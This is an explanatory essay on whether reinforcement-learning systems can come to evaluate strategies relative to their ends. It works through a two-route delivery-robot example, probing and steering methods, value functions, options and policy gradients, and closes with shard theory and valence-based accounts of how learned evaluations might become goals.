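# Whether a Learning System Can Come to Judge Which Strategies Suit Which Ends

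## What it would mean for a system to evaluate strategies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, and a training process scores the result numerically and adjusts the system so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. Systems that learn this way tend to develop recognisable ways of working. A program that solves mathematics problems may come to check every step, and a delivery robot may come to use one corridor and avoid another. An onlooker will readily say that the robot judges the first corridor to be better.

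That description may or may not match what happens inside the robot. The robot might evaluate the two corridors internally and choose by that evaluation, or it might just have acquired a habit. Any such evaluation might have arisen through just pattern matching over the robot's own internal states. In either case, people want to know what follows about the robot's goals and preferences. Much of the disagreement comes from words that people use loosely in everyday speech, so this section starts by defining them.

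### The vocabulary

A *strategy* is a way of pursuing an end, and it covers many single actions. For example, "check each step" is a strategy, while writing one line of algebra is an action. The *end* is the outcome that the strategy serves, such as a correct answer. Some ends are instrumental, meaning they matter only for what they lead to. In a grid world from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent has to fetch a key before it can open the door that blocks the way to its target square. Fetching the key is an instrumental end, and reaching the square is the final end within that task.

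A *policy* is the complete mapping from situations to actions that a system follows. It might specify turning left at one junction, turning right at another, and stopping when the battery runs low. Complete policies get large very fast. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher Pollock calculated that a world with only 300 yes-or-no features has 2^300 possible states, roughly 10^90, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Any real agent therefore has to treat many situations alike, and strategies are one way to do this.

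*Reward* is the number that the training process gives for an outcome, for example one point for each piece of rubbish that a cleaning robot picks up. Reward changes the system, but the system need not represent or want it. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that these points strengthen the computations that recognise rubbish, seek it out and put it away, and that this is different from giving the robot a desire for points. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in the simplest kind of training, the reward arrives after the network has finished with an input, so it can alter only how the network handles later inputs.

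A *preference* is a stable tendency to choose one option over another, whatever mechanism produces it. *An Ontological Model of User Preferences* (2023) likewise defines it as a disposition towards some of the available choices. A robot that takes the short corridor nine times in ten has a preference in this thin sense. A *goal* is an outcome around which a system organises its behaviour as circumstances change. If someone blocks the short corridor and the robot finds another way to the same desk, its goal is more likely to be reaching the desk than using the corridor.

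Pollock distinguishes between using values to select goals and using them to decide which plans to adopt. A plan may reach its goal and still be a bad plan. In his example, a friend offers an agent a dish of vanilla ice cream on condition that it eat a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle gets the agent the ice cream, but by then the ice cream has lost much of its appeal. Evaluating strategies is part of deciding which plans to adopt, and a system could be good at it without having any part in selecting the goals.

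An *internal representation* is a state inside a system that stands in for something, as a mark on a map stands in for a town. *Use and usability* (2026) starts from a similar definition and keeps "internal state" as the neutral term for anything a researcher can measure inside a system, whether or not it represents anything. The neutral term is useful because a state can easily correlate with something without representing it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives the example of the bimetallic strip in an old thermostat, which bends as it warms. Its shape varies with temperature, but calling the shape a representation adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

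Finally, *pattern matching* is a learned mapping that responds to a configuration because similar ones appeared in training. For example, a spam filter might flag a message because it resembles earlier spam. The configuration can also be inside the system, as when one layer of a neural network responds to a pattern of activity in the previous layer.

### Cold ice cream and good ice cream

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) defines an *evaluative representation* as one of how favourable an object is to the system in its current context, as opposed to a property that merely describes the object. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. Under the paper's criteria, an evaluative representation must predict what the system chooses and shift when the system's preference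 shifts, and tampering with it must change the choice.

Describing a strategy and evaluating it are not cleanly separate. A state that encodes "this route gets there 95% of the time" describes the route, but for a system that needs to get there, an evaluation of the route would consist of the same information. Butlin suggests that, on the input side, an evaluative state may have to track how good or bad a thing is, and that tracking goodness always means tracking some descriptive property. On the output side, he says, the state has to motivate a fitting action towards the thing, such as approaching it or stopping it. He contrasts this with an animal conditioned to turn left at a certain junction. The junction triggers the turn, but the turn involves no stance for or against the junction.

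In slides on the same theme, de Font Reaulx also defines value by what it does, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. New information can revise this value directly. If I want a donut and then read that it has 600 calories, I want it less. New information has no comparable way to change the turn at the junction.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) challenges the view that description comes first and evaluation second. It proposes a single kind of state representation that combines the two, which would mean that an agent's goals already shape how it divides up its situation. Description and evaluation are still distinct roles, even if one state can fill both.

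An evaluative representation, in the sense used here, need not be felt or involve any pleasure. Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that current experiments do not adequately separate states that play the role of pleasure or displeasure from related things such as preferences, value judgements and role-play.

### Two routes

Suppose a system can reach its destination by two routes. Route A takes 2 minutes and succeeds 70% of the time. Route B takes 6 minutes and succeeds 95% of the time. Which route is better depends on the end the system is pursuing.

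If the end is to arrive within 3 minutes, A scores 0.70. B scores 0, because even a successful trip by B arrives three minutes late. If the end is to arrive at all, A still scores 0.70 but B scores 0.95, so the ranking reverses even though the routes are the same.

Ends can also vary by degree. If an arrival is worth 1 and each minute on the road subtracts a fixed amount c, whether or not the trip succeeds, route A is worth 0.70 − 2c and route B is worth 0.95 − 6c. The two are equal when c = 0.0625.

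| End | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive within 3 minutes | 0.70 | 0 | A |
| Arrive at all | 0.70 | 0.95 | B |
| Arrive, each minute costing 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | A |
| Arrive, each minute costing 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |

A fixed liking for one route, however strong, cannot reproduce the last column. A system that gets it right needs an *end-relative evaluation*, one whose ranking of the strategies changes in the right way when the end changes. This differs from the shift that Gilg and colleagues look for. Telling a system that it strongly likes route A might raise its internal rating of A, but that is a new liking, and a system could acquire many new likings without working out which route serves the end. How training could produce the scores themselves is a question about value functions, which estimate future reward.

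Now suppose that every trip in training had the three-minute deadline. One system has memorised "take A". Another works out whether A or B is more likely to achieve the current end and takes that one. Both take A, succeed 70% of the time and collect the same reward, so we could not tell them apart however many more trips of this kind they made. If the deadline is then removed, the first system still takes A and succeeds 70% of the time, while the second switches to B and succeeds 95% of the time.

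Psychologists have long relied on a test with this logic, called outcome devaluation. The experimenter trains an action, makes its outcome worthless, and watches whether the action stops. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) distinguishes goal-directed actions, which depend on the outcome they should bring, from habitual actions, which a cue triggers whatever the outcome is now worth. The test exists because the same action may come from goal-directed control, from habit or from both together, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes.

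Changing the end once is still a weak test. A third system, trained on both kinds of trip, may learn two habits, taking A when there is a deadline and B when there is not. It would then pass the test above perfectly. But given a ten-minute deadline, it would take A, even though B would arrive in time and succeed more often. The test needs ends that the training did not include. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* similarly cautions that simple devaluation tasks have many possible solutions, so behaviour alone is weak evidence of which one an agent has found.

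This also weakens the objection that a system is "just pattern matching". *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) separates states that a system has tuned to statistical regularities from states whose content the system can manipulate, and it argues that several failures of language models on logic problems are consistent with mere tuning. That worry is fair for the system with two habits. But "pattern matching" describes how a mapping came about, not what it responds to. One learned mapping may respond to the word "deadline", another to the relation between the deadline and the travel time, and the second would handle the ten-minute case correctly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* offers a usable standard: a state should generalise in a way that fits the content we ascribe to it, and we should be able to distinguish that content from the cue that triggers the state.

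### Five claims

People who say that a system "values" a strategy may be claiming any of five things:

- The system acts as if it valued something. It takes the quick route whenever time is short, as a punctual person would.
- An observer can read an evaluation from its internal states. Something in the network rises and falls with how well each route would do.
- That evaluation drives its choices. Had the internal rating been different, the system would have taken the other route.
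- The evaluation is end-relative. The rating of route B drops when a three-minute deadline appears and recovers when the deadline becomes ten.
- The system has ends of its own. Arriving matters to the system, and is more than a target that someone typed in.

None of these guarantees the next. The memorised habit looks like valuing punctuality but involves no evaluation. A network may also rank the routes correctly internally but act on something else, which is known as value-policy dissociation. And an influence on choice may be unrelated to the end. In another of the grid worlds in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, two equally good paths lead to the target, and one passes a key that opens nothing. The paper reports that such useless objects systematically influenced the agent across its tests, and conjectures that this is perhaps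 because keys so often mean progress in games.

A system can evaluate strategies relative to an end without having that end itself. For example, navigation software ranks routes differently depending on whether the user asks for the fastest route or one that avoids tolls. It recommends routes based on that ranking, but nobody supposes that the software wants to reach the destination.

Observing a system's choices can only support the claim that it acts as if it evaluates strategies. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for the idea that people's choices show what they prefer, but that inference needs evidence or assumptions beyond the choices themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person is working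 to frustrate their own preferences, since that hypothesis can fit the same behaviour. To show more than as-if evaluation, researchers have to examine the system's internal workings.

### Probes and steering

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called *activations*, with each layer computing a new list from the one before. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity from those numbers. In the two-route example, they would run the system on a few thousand trips, record the activations just before each choice, and label each trip with route B's score for the end that applied on that trip. They would then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is as close as possible to the label. If the sum also matches the label on trips not used in the fitting, the activations carry information about the score.

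That supports only the claim that an observer can read an evaluation from the system. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, lists "the model uses P" among the conclusions that a probe cannot support. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the quantity. A flexible enough probe can even find structure in noise, so careful studies also train the probe on random labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches there.

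The quantity a probe is meant to find may also be stated in the prompt. *Before the Choice* (2026) aimed to find whether language models represent where an unchosen path would have led. An audit before the main experiment showed that in all 300 pilot worlds the target equalled the smallest reward printed in the problem, so a probe could have succeeded by reading off that number. The same problem can arise with the two routes. If the prompt states that B succeeds 95% of the time, a probe that recovers 0.95 has found only a description of B. A better target is B's score under the current end, which falls to 0 under the three-minute deadline while the 95% in the prompt stays the same. If a probe tracks the score through such changes, that is evidence that the evaluation it reads is relative to the end.

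*Steering* tests whether the system uses what the probe has found. Researchers take a direction v in activation space, often the average activation in one kind of case minus the average in another. While the network runs, they change the activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding the "this route is good" direction to the tokens that describe route B makes the system take B, and subtracting it makes the system avoid B, the direction influences the choice. Researchers can also delete a direction and see what changes, though Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour proves little, since a network may store the same information twice.

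The places in a model where a probe can read information are not always the places where changing the activations changes the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in image models that count objects. At some places in the final layer, a probe could read the count but swapping in other activations no longer affected the answer. Swaps at some places in the middle layers flipped the answer, even though a probe could read little there. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the features behind a probe for true and false statements in one language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Deleting the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Over five resamples, the gap between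 the first two narrowed to about 10% against 6%, so the effect is real but modest, and it comes from one model on one task.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) treats successful readout and steering together as a stricter test than either alone. The combined test is still limited because, as Barez and colleagues note, steering may disturb several features at once or produce the expected behaviour by a path the network does not normally take. Steering therefore shows that a direction can influence choice, but not how the system ordinarily chooses.

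The most informative test of whether an evaluation depends on the end and also controls which strategy the system chooses combines the two tools with a change of end. Researchers could run the system once with the three-minute deadline and once without it. They could then take the component that the probe reads, copy only that from the first run into the second, and check whether the system now takes route A even without a deadline.

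Even that would not tell us whether the system has ends of its own, because it might be computing what serves whichever end the prompt names. Evidence on that question has to come from elsewhere, for instance from what a system pursues when nobody has set it a task. Language models are harder to assess because they adopt personas, characters such as the default helpful assistant. Gilg and colleagues point out that the preferences a model displays may belong to the persona rather than to the model.

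## How reinforcement learning produces evaluations of strategies

To choose between two routes on their merits, a system must estimate beforehand how each trip will turn out. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, called *value*, and well-understood procedures for learning it from experience.

### Reward and value

In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas uses a cup of coffee to explain the difference between reward and value. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because it is a necessary step towards the coffee.

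Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give the usual definition. The value of a situation s, for a system that follows a given policy, is

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward after the next step, r₂ the reward after the step after that, and so on. E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. Value depends on the policy, since grinding beans is worth little to someone who will throw the grounds away. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is defined the same way, except that the system takes action a first and then follows its policy.

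Suppose that arriving gives a reward of 1 and that each minute on the road is one step. Route A (2 minutes, 70% success) has the value 0.70γ, and route B (6 minutes, 95% success) has the value 0.95γ⁵. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 0.63 and B 0.56. With γ = 0.95, A is worth 0.67 and B 0.74. The ranking flips at about γ = 0.926, so the discount rate acts like a penalty for each minute and belongs to the description of the end. From here on γ is 1 unless stated otherwise, so the value of a route is the chance that the trip achieves the end.

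The definition implies the Bellman equation: the value of the present situation equals the average sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next situation. A system can therefore check an estimate against the one it makes a step later, without waiting for the final outcome.

### Learning from the gap between two estimates

Haas illustrates this with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday the forecast for Saturday drops to 60%. The forecaster could wait until Saturday to find out how good Monday's forecast was. Temporal-difference learning instead lowers Monday's forecast as soon as Tuesday's comes in. The gap between the two is the *temporal-difference error*:

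δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

A step size α sets how much of the gap to close. With α = 0.1, Monday's forecast falls from 90% to 87%.

To store its estimates, a simple system describes each situation by a list of numbers φ, its *features*, and keeps a list of weights w of the same length. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, which gives V = w·φ. After each step it changes the weights by the rule

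w ← w + αδφ

A feature that was 0 leaves its weight unchanged, so only the features that were active take the credit or the blame.

Suppose a delivery robot has one feature for each route and learns with a step size of 0.1. Route A succeeds 70% of the time, and the robot's estimate for it starts at 0.50. If the trip succeeds, the reward is 1 and nothing follows, so δ = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 and the estimate rises to 0.55. If the trip fails, δ = −0.50 and the estimate falls to 0.45. At any estimate V, the average change per trip is 0.1 × (0.70 − V), which is positive below 0.70 and negative above it. On average, the estimate reaches 0.63 after ten trips and 0.68 after twenty. Because recent trips always count most, it keeps varying by about 0.1 on either side of 0.70. A smaller step size makes the estimate steadier but slower to approach 0.70.

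On a longer route, the robot can learn before it arrives. Suppose route B includes a lift. Once the robot has learned that a broken lift means failure, V(next) drops to 0 when it finds the lift broken, and its estimate for B falls immediately. The robot learned both the figure of 0.70 and the significance of the lift from its errors, without anyone programming them in.

### A template and a representation

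The sum w·φ is literally pattern matching. The weights are a learned template, the features are the current pattern, and the sum is high when the pattern contains features that the template weights positively. In a deep network, φ can be the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. The network then compares its template with a representation it has learned to produce.

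A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but researchers fit it from outside the system. The value weights are part of the system, so if the robot picks the route with the higher sum, changing the sums can change which route it picks.

Matching also lets the system judge cases it has never met. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) picture features as overlapping circles on a map, where each place activates every circle it lies in. An update at one place changes the weights of those circles, which also changes the estimate at every other place inside them. The more circles two places share, the more an update at one affects the other. Larger circles spread each update over more of the map, although with enough training large and small circles can reach much the same accuracy. How well the system judges an untried strategy therefore depends on whether its features group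 together cases that turn out alike.

The result is still an estimate. The number 0.70 comes from a template, and it also tracks how often route A succeeds, because the errors adjusted it to that value. What a template can represent still depends on the features available to it, which becomes important once the end can vary.

### Why adding scores fails

Suppose that some trips now have a three-minute deadline and others have none. A simple design would give the robot one weight for each route and one for each end, and let it add them:

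V(route, end) = u(route) + v(end)

Such a robot can learn that one route does better overall and that trips without a deadline go better overall, but it cannot learn to switch routes. For any given end, the difference between the routes is

[u(A) + v(end)] − [u(B) + v(end)] = u(A) − u(B)

The end has dropped out. The true difference is 0.70 − 0 = 0.70 with the deadline and 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 without it, and no single number can be both positive and negative. If the robot tries every combination equally often, the sums that fit best are these:

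| End | Route A, true | Route B, true | Route A, best sum | Route B, best sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive within 3 minutes | 0.70 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Arrive at all | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Route A leads by 0.225 in both rows, so the robot takes A whichever end it is given. More training would not help, because the features cause the problem.

Sutton and Barto describe the same limit on a map covered only with horizontal and vertical stripes. The system cannot learn something about one crossing alone, because whatever it learns there also applies to the rest of the row and column. To do that, it needs rectangles, which respond to a specific combination of row and column.

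The equivalent for the robot is a feature that is active only for "route B with a deadline". Weights of 0.70 for route A, 0.95 for route B and −0.95 for the combination give all four values exactly. But these weights only express a pair of habits as numbers, and with a ten-minute deadline the combined feature would still reduce B's value to 0.

A better feature would subtract the time allowed from the travel time and switch on only if the result is positive. For route B and a three-minute deadline, 6 − 3 is positive, so the penalty applies. For a ten-minute deadline, 6 − 10 is negative, so B stays at 0.95. A unit in a hidden layer can do this because it computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a cut-off. Training can adjust the unit's input weights by passing the error back through the network.

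Training may not find the better feature. If the robot only ever meets the three-minute deadline and no deadline, both features remove the error completely, so reducing the error does not favour either one. Training with varied deadlines would favour the better feature, because a robot with a fixed penalty for B would keep making mistakes on the longer ones.

### Values that take the goal as an input

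In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues trained networks to estimate V(s, g), the value of situation s for goal g. In their grid worlds, a goal was usually a square to reach. Entering it gave a reward of 1 and ended the attempt, so V(s, g) approximated the discounted chance of reaching g from s when the agent was trying to reach g.

One of their designs feeds the situation and the goal into a single network. Another turns the situation and the goal each into a short list of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. Multiplying lets the goal change how much each aspect of the situation counts, which adding the entries instead would not do. Two entries per list are enough for the two routes. If A is (0.70, 0.70), B is (0, 0.95), the deadline is (1, 0) and no deadline is (0, 1), this calculation gives all four correct values.

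The important test was on goals left out of training. In a small world with deadly lava squares, Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of the possible goals, and its values were good enough to guide useful behaviour towards the other half. A harder test used a maze of four rooms, with training goals in only three. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the best possible behaviour 100%, the network scored about 24% on goals in the fourth room, which is better than chance but far from competent. It helped that training had already included the fourth room's squares as situations, because the design let the network reuse what it had learned about them when they became goals.

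They also tried the arcade game Ms. Pacman, making each pellet on the screen a separate goal. A network trained on the learned values for 29 pellets produced recognisable value maps for five pellets it had not been trained on. When they trained a network directly on rewards instead of on learned values, learning was prone to instability, and the network generalised well only if training covered about a quarter of the possible pairs of situation and goal.

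These results show that a system can evaluate strategies relative to ends it was not trained on, although nearly all the ends were places to reach. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for learning at several timescales, defines a goal more broadly, as a description g, a reward function for that goal, and a continuation function that sets how far into the future outcomes still count. Under a three-minute deadline, the continuation function would drop to 0 when the time ran out, provided that the robot's representation of its situation included a clock.

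In all this work, the goal comes from outside the learning system. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes the usual procedure, in which a goal is drawn at random at the start of each attempt and stays fixed until the attempt ends. Schaul and colleagues explicitly leave open where goals come from. Like navigation software, their networks can rank situations for many different goals without having any goals themselves.

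### Strategies as options

So far a route has counted as a single choice, but driving it takes many turns. Sutton and colleagues use the term *option* for a course of action that runs over several steps. An option has a set of situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. In their example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops when the door is open. "Check each step" can be described the same way. It can start when there is a problem to solve, its policy is to check every line, and it stops at the final answer.

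An option o has a value Q(s, o), which is the expected discounted reward from following o until it stops and then carrying on with the usual policy. If the option ran for k steps, collected a discounted reward r and ended in situation s′, the update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

where the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. The bracket contains the temporal-difference error again, now stretched over k steps. A system that can learn the value of single actions therefore needs hardly any new machinery to learn the value of whole strategies.

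Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move had a one-in-three chance of going in the wrong direction. They gave the agent eight options, each taking it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's hallways. When the goal was a hallway, two rounds of planning with single moves gave accurate values only to squares within two steps of the goal, while two rounds with the options produced values for the whole map. Agents that learned by trial and error also reached the goal much faster with the options, even on the first attempt.

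The advantage depended on having suitable strategies, because learned values can rank only the strategies a system already has. When the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent limited to the hallway options did worse in the long run than one that could also make single moves. No option ended at the goal, so the limited agent could reach it only by chance while passing between hallways.

The researchers supplied the hallway options, and the system learned only the values. A system can also learn the strategies themselves. Sutton and colleagues propose using subgoals to improve existing options. Schaul and colleagues point out that a goal-conditioned value function yields an option for every goal g, which is to move towards states with higher V(s, g) until it reaches g.

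An agent can also use option values to evaluate whether its current strategy is still worth following. At each step, it can compare the value of continuing with the current option against the value of dropping it and choosing again, and switch if the second is higher. For the robot on route B, a broken lift would lower the value of continuing and leave the value of turning back roughly unchanged.

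### Stored values and looking ahead

The values described so far are *cached*, meaning that the system learns them from experience, stores them and looks them up when it has to choose. A system with a model of its surroundings can instead compute values when it needs them. It works out where each choice, and the choices that follow it, would lead, and then picks the most promising sequence. Haas compares this to a chess player thinking several moves ahead, and notes that researchers often associate cached values with habit and looking ahead with goal-directed choice.

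When the end changes, a robot that relies on stored values adapts more slowly than one that looks ahead. Suppose that, after many trips without a deadline, the robot has stored values of 0.95 for B and 0.70 for A, and doesn't receive the end as an input. It then gets a three-minute deadline. With a step size of 0.1, each late arrival multiplies the value of B by 0.9, so B falls below A only after three late trips, when its value reaches 0.69. A robot that looks ahead compares B's six minutes with the three-minute deadline and switches to A before the first trip.

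Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, however, because ten choices at each of six steps make a million possible sequences. Options reduce the work by letting the system predict where a whole strategy will end and how much reward it will collect along the way, instead of simulating each step. If those predictions are wrong, the values the system calculates from them will be wrong too.

Goal-conditioned values fall between the two. They are stored, but the ranking changes as soon as the goal input changes, without new trips or search. They work only for goals similar enough to those in training, as the fourth room showed.

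A robot with cached values would fail psychologists' outcome devaluation test because it would keep taking route B for a while. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a system lacks an internal evaluation, since the robot would still be choosing by an outdated one. A stored value also doesn't include the reason a route was good, which is one starting point for theories of how learned evaluations turn into goals.

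### Choosing without consulting a value

A system can also learn to choose well without storing any values. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely in proportion to how well things went afterwards. Suppose that the robot has a single adjustable number θ. When θ is 0 it takes each route half the time, and the higher θ is, the more often it takes A. After a successful trip by A, training raises θ a little, and after a successful trip by B it lowers it. Failed trips pay 0 and change nothing. If p is the current probability of taking A, the average change per trip without a deadline is

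α × p(1 − p) × (0.70 − 0.95)

This is negative, so the robot drifts towards B. The drift continues until the robot takes B nearly every time, rather than stopping at 0.70 or 0.95. The same would happen, only more slowly, if B were just slightly better. At the end, θ encodes how strongly the robot prefers B but not how good B is. The robot has a stable preference and behaves as if it had compared the routes, but it uses no value for either route when it acts.

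Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the training program has the model write several answers to the same problem, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, with a weight of +0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of −0.25 (some versions rescale these numbers). The model has no *critic*, a component that estimates value, and training changes only its tendency to produce certain answers.

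Some researchers have proposed policy-gradient models of animal behaviour for just this reason, as a way to do without values that may not exist in the brain. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these methods avoid value only in acting and still need it for learning. The basic theorem behind the methods gives the direction in which to change the policy as

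∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)]

J is the expected total reward, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇ stands for the change that increases a quantity fastest. The formula weights each action by its value, Q(s, a). The simplest method estimates Q from a single sample, using the total reward that followed the action.

Immediate reward is not a substitute for value. Grinding coffee beans brings no reward at the time, so a rule that used only immediate reward would never reinforce it. Fox and Loewenstein note that the substitution works when a single choice leads directly to a reward, because reward and value are then the same on average. Many behavioural experiments have this form, and Fox and Loewenstein suggest that this has misled people into thinking that policy-gradient methods learn from reward alone. The two-route example also has this form.

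Fox and Loewenstein call the values in these methods "volatile". The learning procedure computes them, uses them for an update and discards them, and the policy cannot look them up when it acts. Their paper does not discuss language models, but the average of 0.25 in the language-model example fits this description well. It is a rough estimate of the model's chance of solving that problem, and it lasts only as long as the update. Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge less common variants that never represent value directly, but point out that a simple calculation could still recover the value from what those variants store.

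The strength of this reply depends on what counts as the agent. Fox and Loewenstein count the whole learning algorithm, which makes sense for an animal that carries its learning machinery with it. A language model usually runs without its training program once training ends, so users interact with the network alone. The argument shows that an evaluation shaped that network's policy, but not that the network contains an evaluation.

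Fox and Loewenstein also stress that the standard notion of value assumes a lot, including that the agent is neutral about risk. An agent that prefers a guaranteed half-payment to a 70% chance of full payment is averse to risk, so expected reward would rank its strategies wrongly. A more general notion of value may cover such cases, but a researcher who looks only for the standard quantity could miss an evaluation that takes another form.

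A network trained without a critic might still come to compute values internally because they help it choose, but whether it needs them depends on its tasks. For the two routes, the rule "take B if there are at least six minutes, otherwise take A" makes the best possible choice for every deadline without scoring either route. If the travel times and success rates vary from trip to trip, the network has to weigh them against each other, and an obvious way is to estimate how well each route would do. Even then, it could compute only which route is better, which Fox and Loewenstein note is often much easier than computing how good each one is. Reinforcement learning theory therefore proves that training can produce an evaluation of strategies relative to an end and let it control choice, but good choices alone do not prove that a particular network has one.

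## Theories of how learned evaluations become goals

A delivery robot may have learned to assign route B a value of 0.95 without caring about the route itself. It takes the route because its trips there tend to succeed, or once did. People also learn from reward, yet they come to care about some things for their own sake. Someone might take up running to lose weight and still run twenty years later, when she no longer thinks about her weight.

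There are several theories of how a learned evaluation could become a goal. Most come from essays rather than experiments, so it helps to ask what observation would count against each one.

### Shard theory and the juice pouch

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory to explain how a few crude rewards could produce human values. A *shard* is a set of learned influences on a person's decisions. It becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it.

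The standard example is a baby who happens to sip from a pouch of apple juice. A hard-wired circuit in her brain detects the sugar and triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever computations led to the sip. At first these are reflexes, such as reaching for a pouch in the middle of her view. She can't yet seek juice that is behind her.

Meanwhile, her brain is learning to predict what she will see and hear next, building a *world model*, an internal picture of her surroundings and how they change. One day there is a juice pouch behind her, and her world model includes it. She happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the old reflex. The reward now also strengthens her tendency to turn round when she believes there is juice behind her. After many such episodes she can plan, and she is more likely to settle on plans that she expects to end in juice. Proponents describe this metaphorically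 as the juice shard "bidding" for those plans, though they compare most shards to thermostats rather than to small agents.

According to the theory, the baby ends up wanting juice rather than reward. Reward can strengthen only computations that took place. Those computations involved juice, and none of them was "do whatever leads to a sugar reward". As an adult, she would have little reason to accept a wire that stimulated her reward circuit directly, because her world model would predict that she would then drink less juice.

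A shard also differs from a value function, which estimates future reward. A shard is only a tendency produced by past rewards. Suppose a cake lover has an operation that ruins the taste of cake for her. She knows she won't enjoy the next slice, but the sight of cake still tempts her, and the temptation fades only after several disappointing slices.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, predicts that simple agents should come to value many proxies for reward at once, namely all those that they can represent and that regularly accompanied reward in training. It bases this prediction on the brain's probably crude way of assigning credit. One rule it considers would strengthen every computation from the last 30 seconds except those already running just before that. A single lollipop would then strengthen many things that happened to accompany it, including random twitches,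 but twitches would not build up because they don't reliably lead to reward. The overview contrasts its prediction with the views that an agent settles on one proxy at random and that it always pursues reward itself.

We could test shard theory on a robot that earns its reward at a desk. In training, the desk always has a lamp on it and stands on a blue carpet. Afterwards, we put the desk, the lamp and the carpet in different rooms. The theory predicts that each will attract the robot to some extent. If the robot could recognise all three but consistently went to one and ignored the others, that would count against the theory.

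Shard theory also offers an explanation of why people manage their own temptations. A shopper may avoid the sweets aisle because seeing sweets would make her crave them. If she simply weighed the pleasure of sweets against her health, she could decide not to buy any and walk down any aisle. *Shard Theory* gives the example of someone who turns down a top law school for fear that it would make them more egotistical. Their other values influence the choice before the egotism has grown.

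Some objections come from psychology. People can learn to reach for a juice box through simple conditioning, without forming a concept of juice that their plans could refer to. They also adopt many of their long-term aims by imitation or instruction rather than through rewards they receive themselves, which Pope and Turner's basic account leaves out. *Shard Theory* predicts that shards capable of planning will work around simpler ones that conflict with them, but addiction and failed diets suggest that this often doesn't happen.

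By the overview's own account, the theory has no good explanation for why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age. An older person may recognise a mistake years later, without any new reward or punishment. If a primitive circuit assigns credit, becoming wiser should not improve how well it does so.

The theory may also be too flexible. Its proponents say it rules out some behaviour, such as people becoming timid among tall sunflowers, because nobody's past rewards would have trained that. But a sceptic can easily invent a past that would, such as one in which people learned to be gentle in quiet gardens and sunflowers remind them of those gardens. The theory is testable only if someone records the rewards before predicting the values, which is nearly impossible for a human childhood but straightforward for an artificial agent.

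### One signal for every thought

Shard theory divides evaluation among many separate tendencies. Steven Byrnes, in *Valence & Normativity*, proposes that the brain uses a single signal instead. In his model, one part of the brain generates thoughts and another assigns each a number, called its *valence*. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, it stays, and the person probably gets up. If it has negative valence, the brain discards it and produces another, probably about staying in bed.

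Valence attaches to a thought about an action rather than to the action itself. Someone may find "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" appealing and "I'll go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" off-putting, although both describe the same trip. So how a person rates a strategy depends on which aspects of it come to mind.

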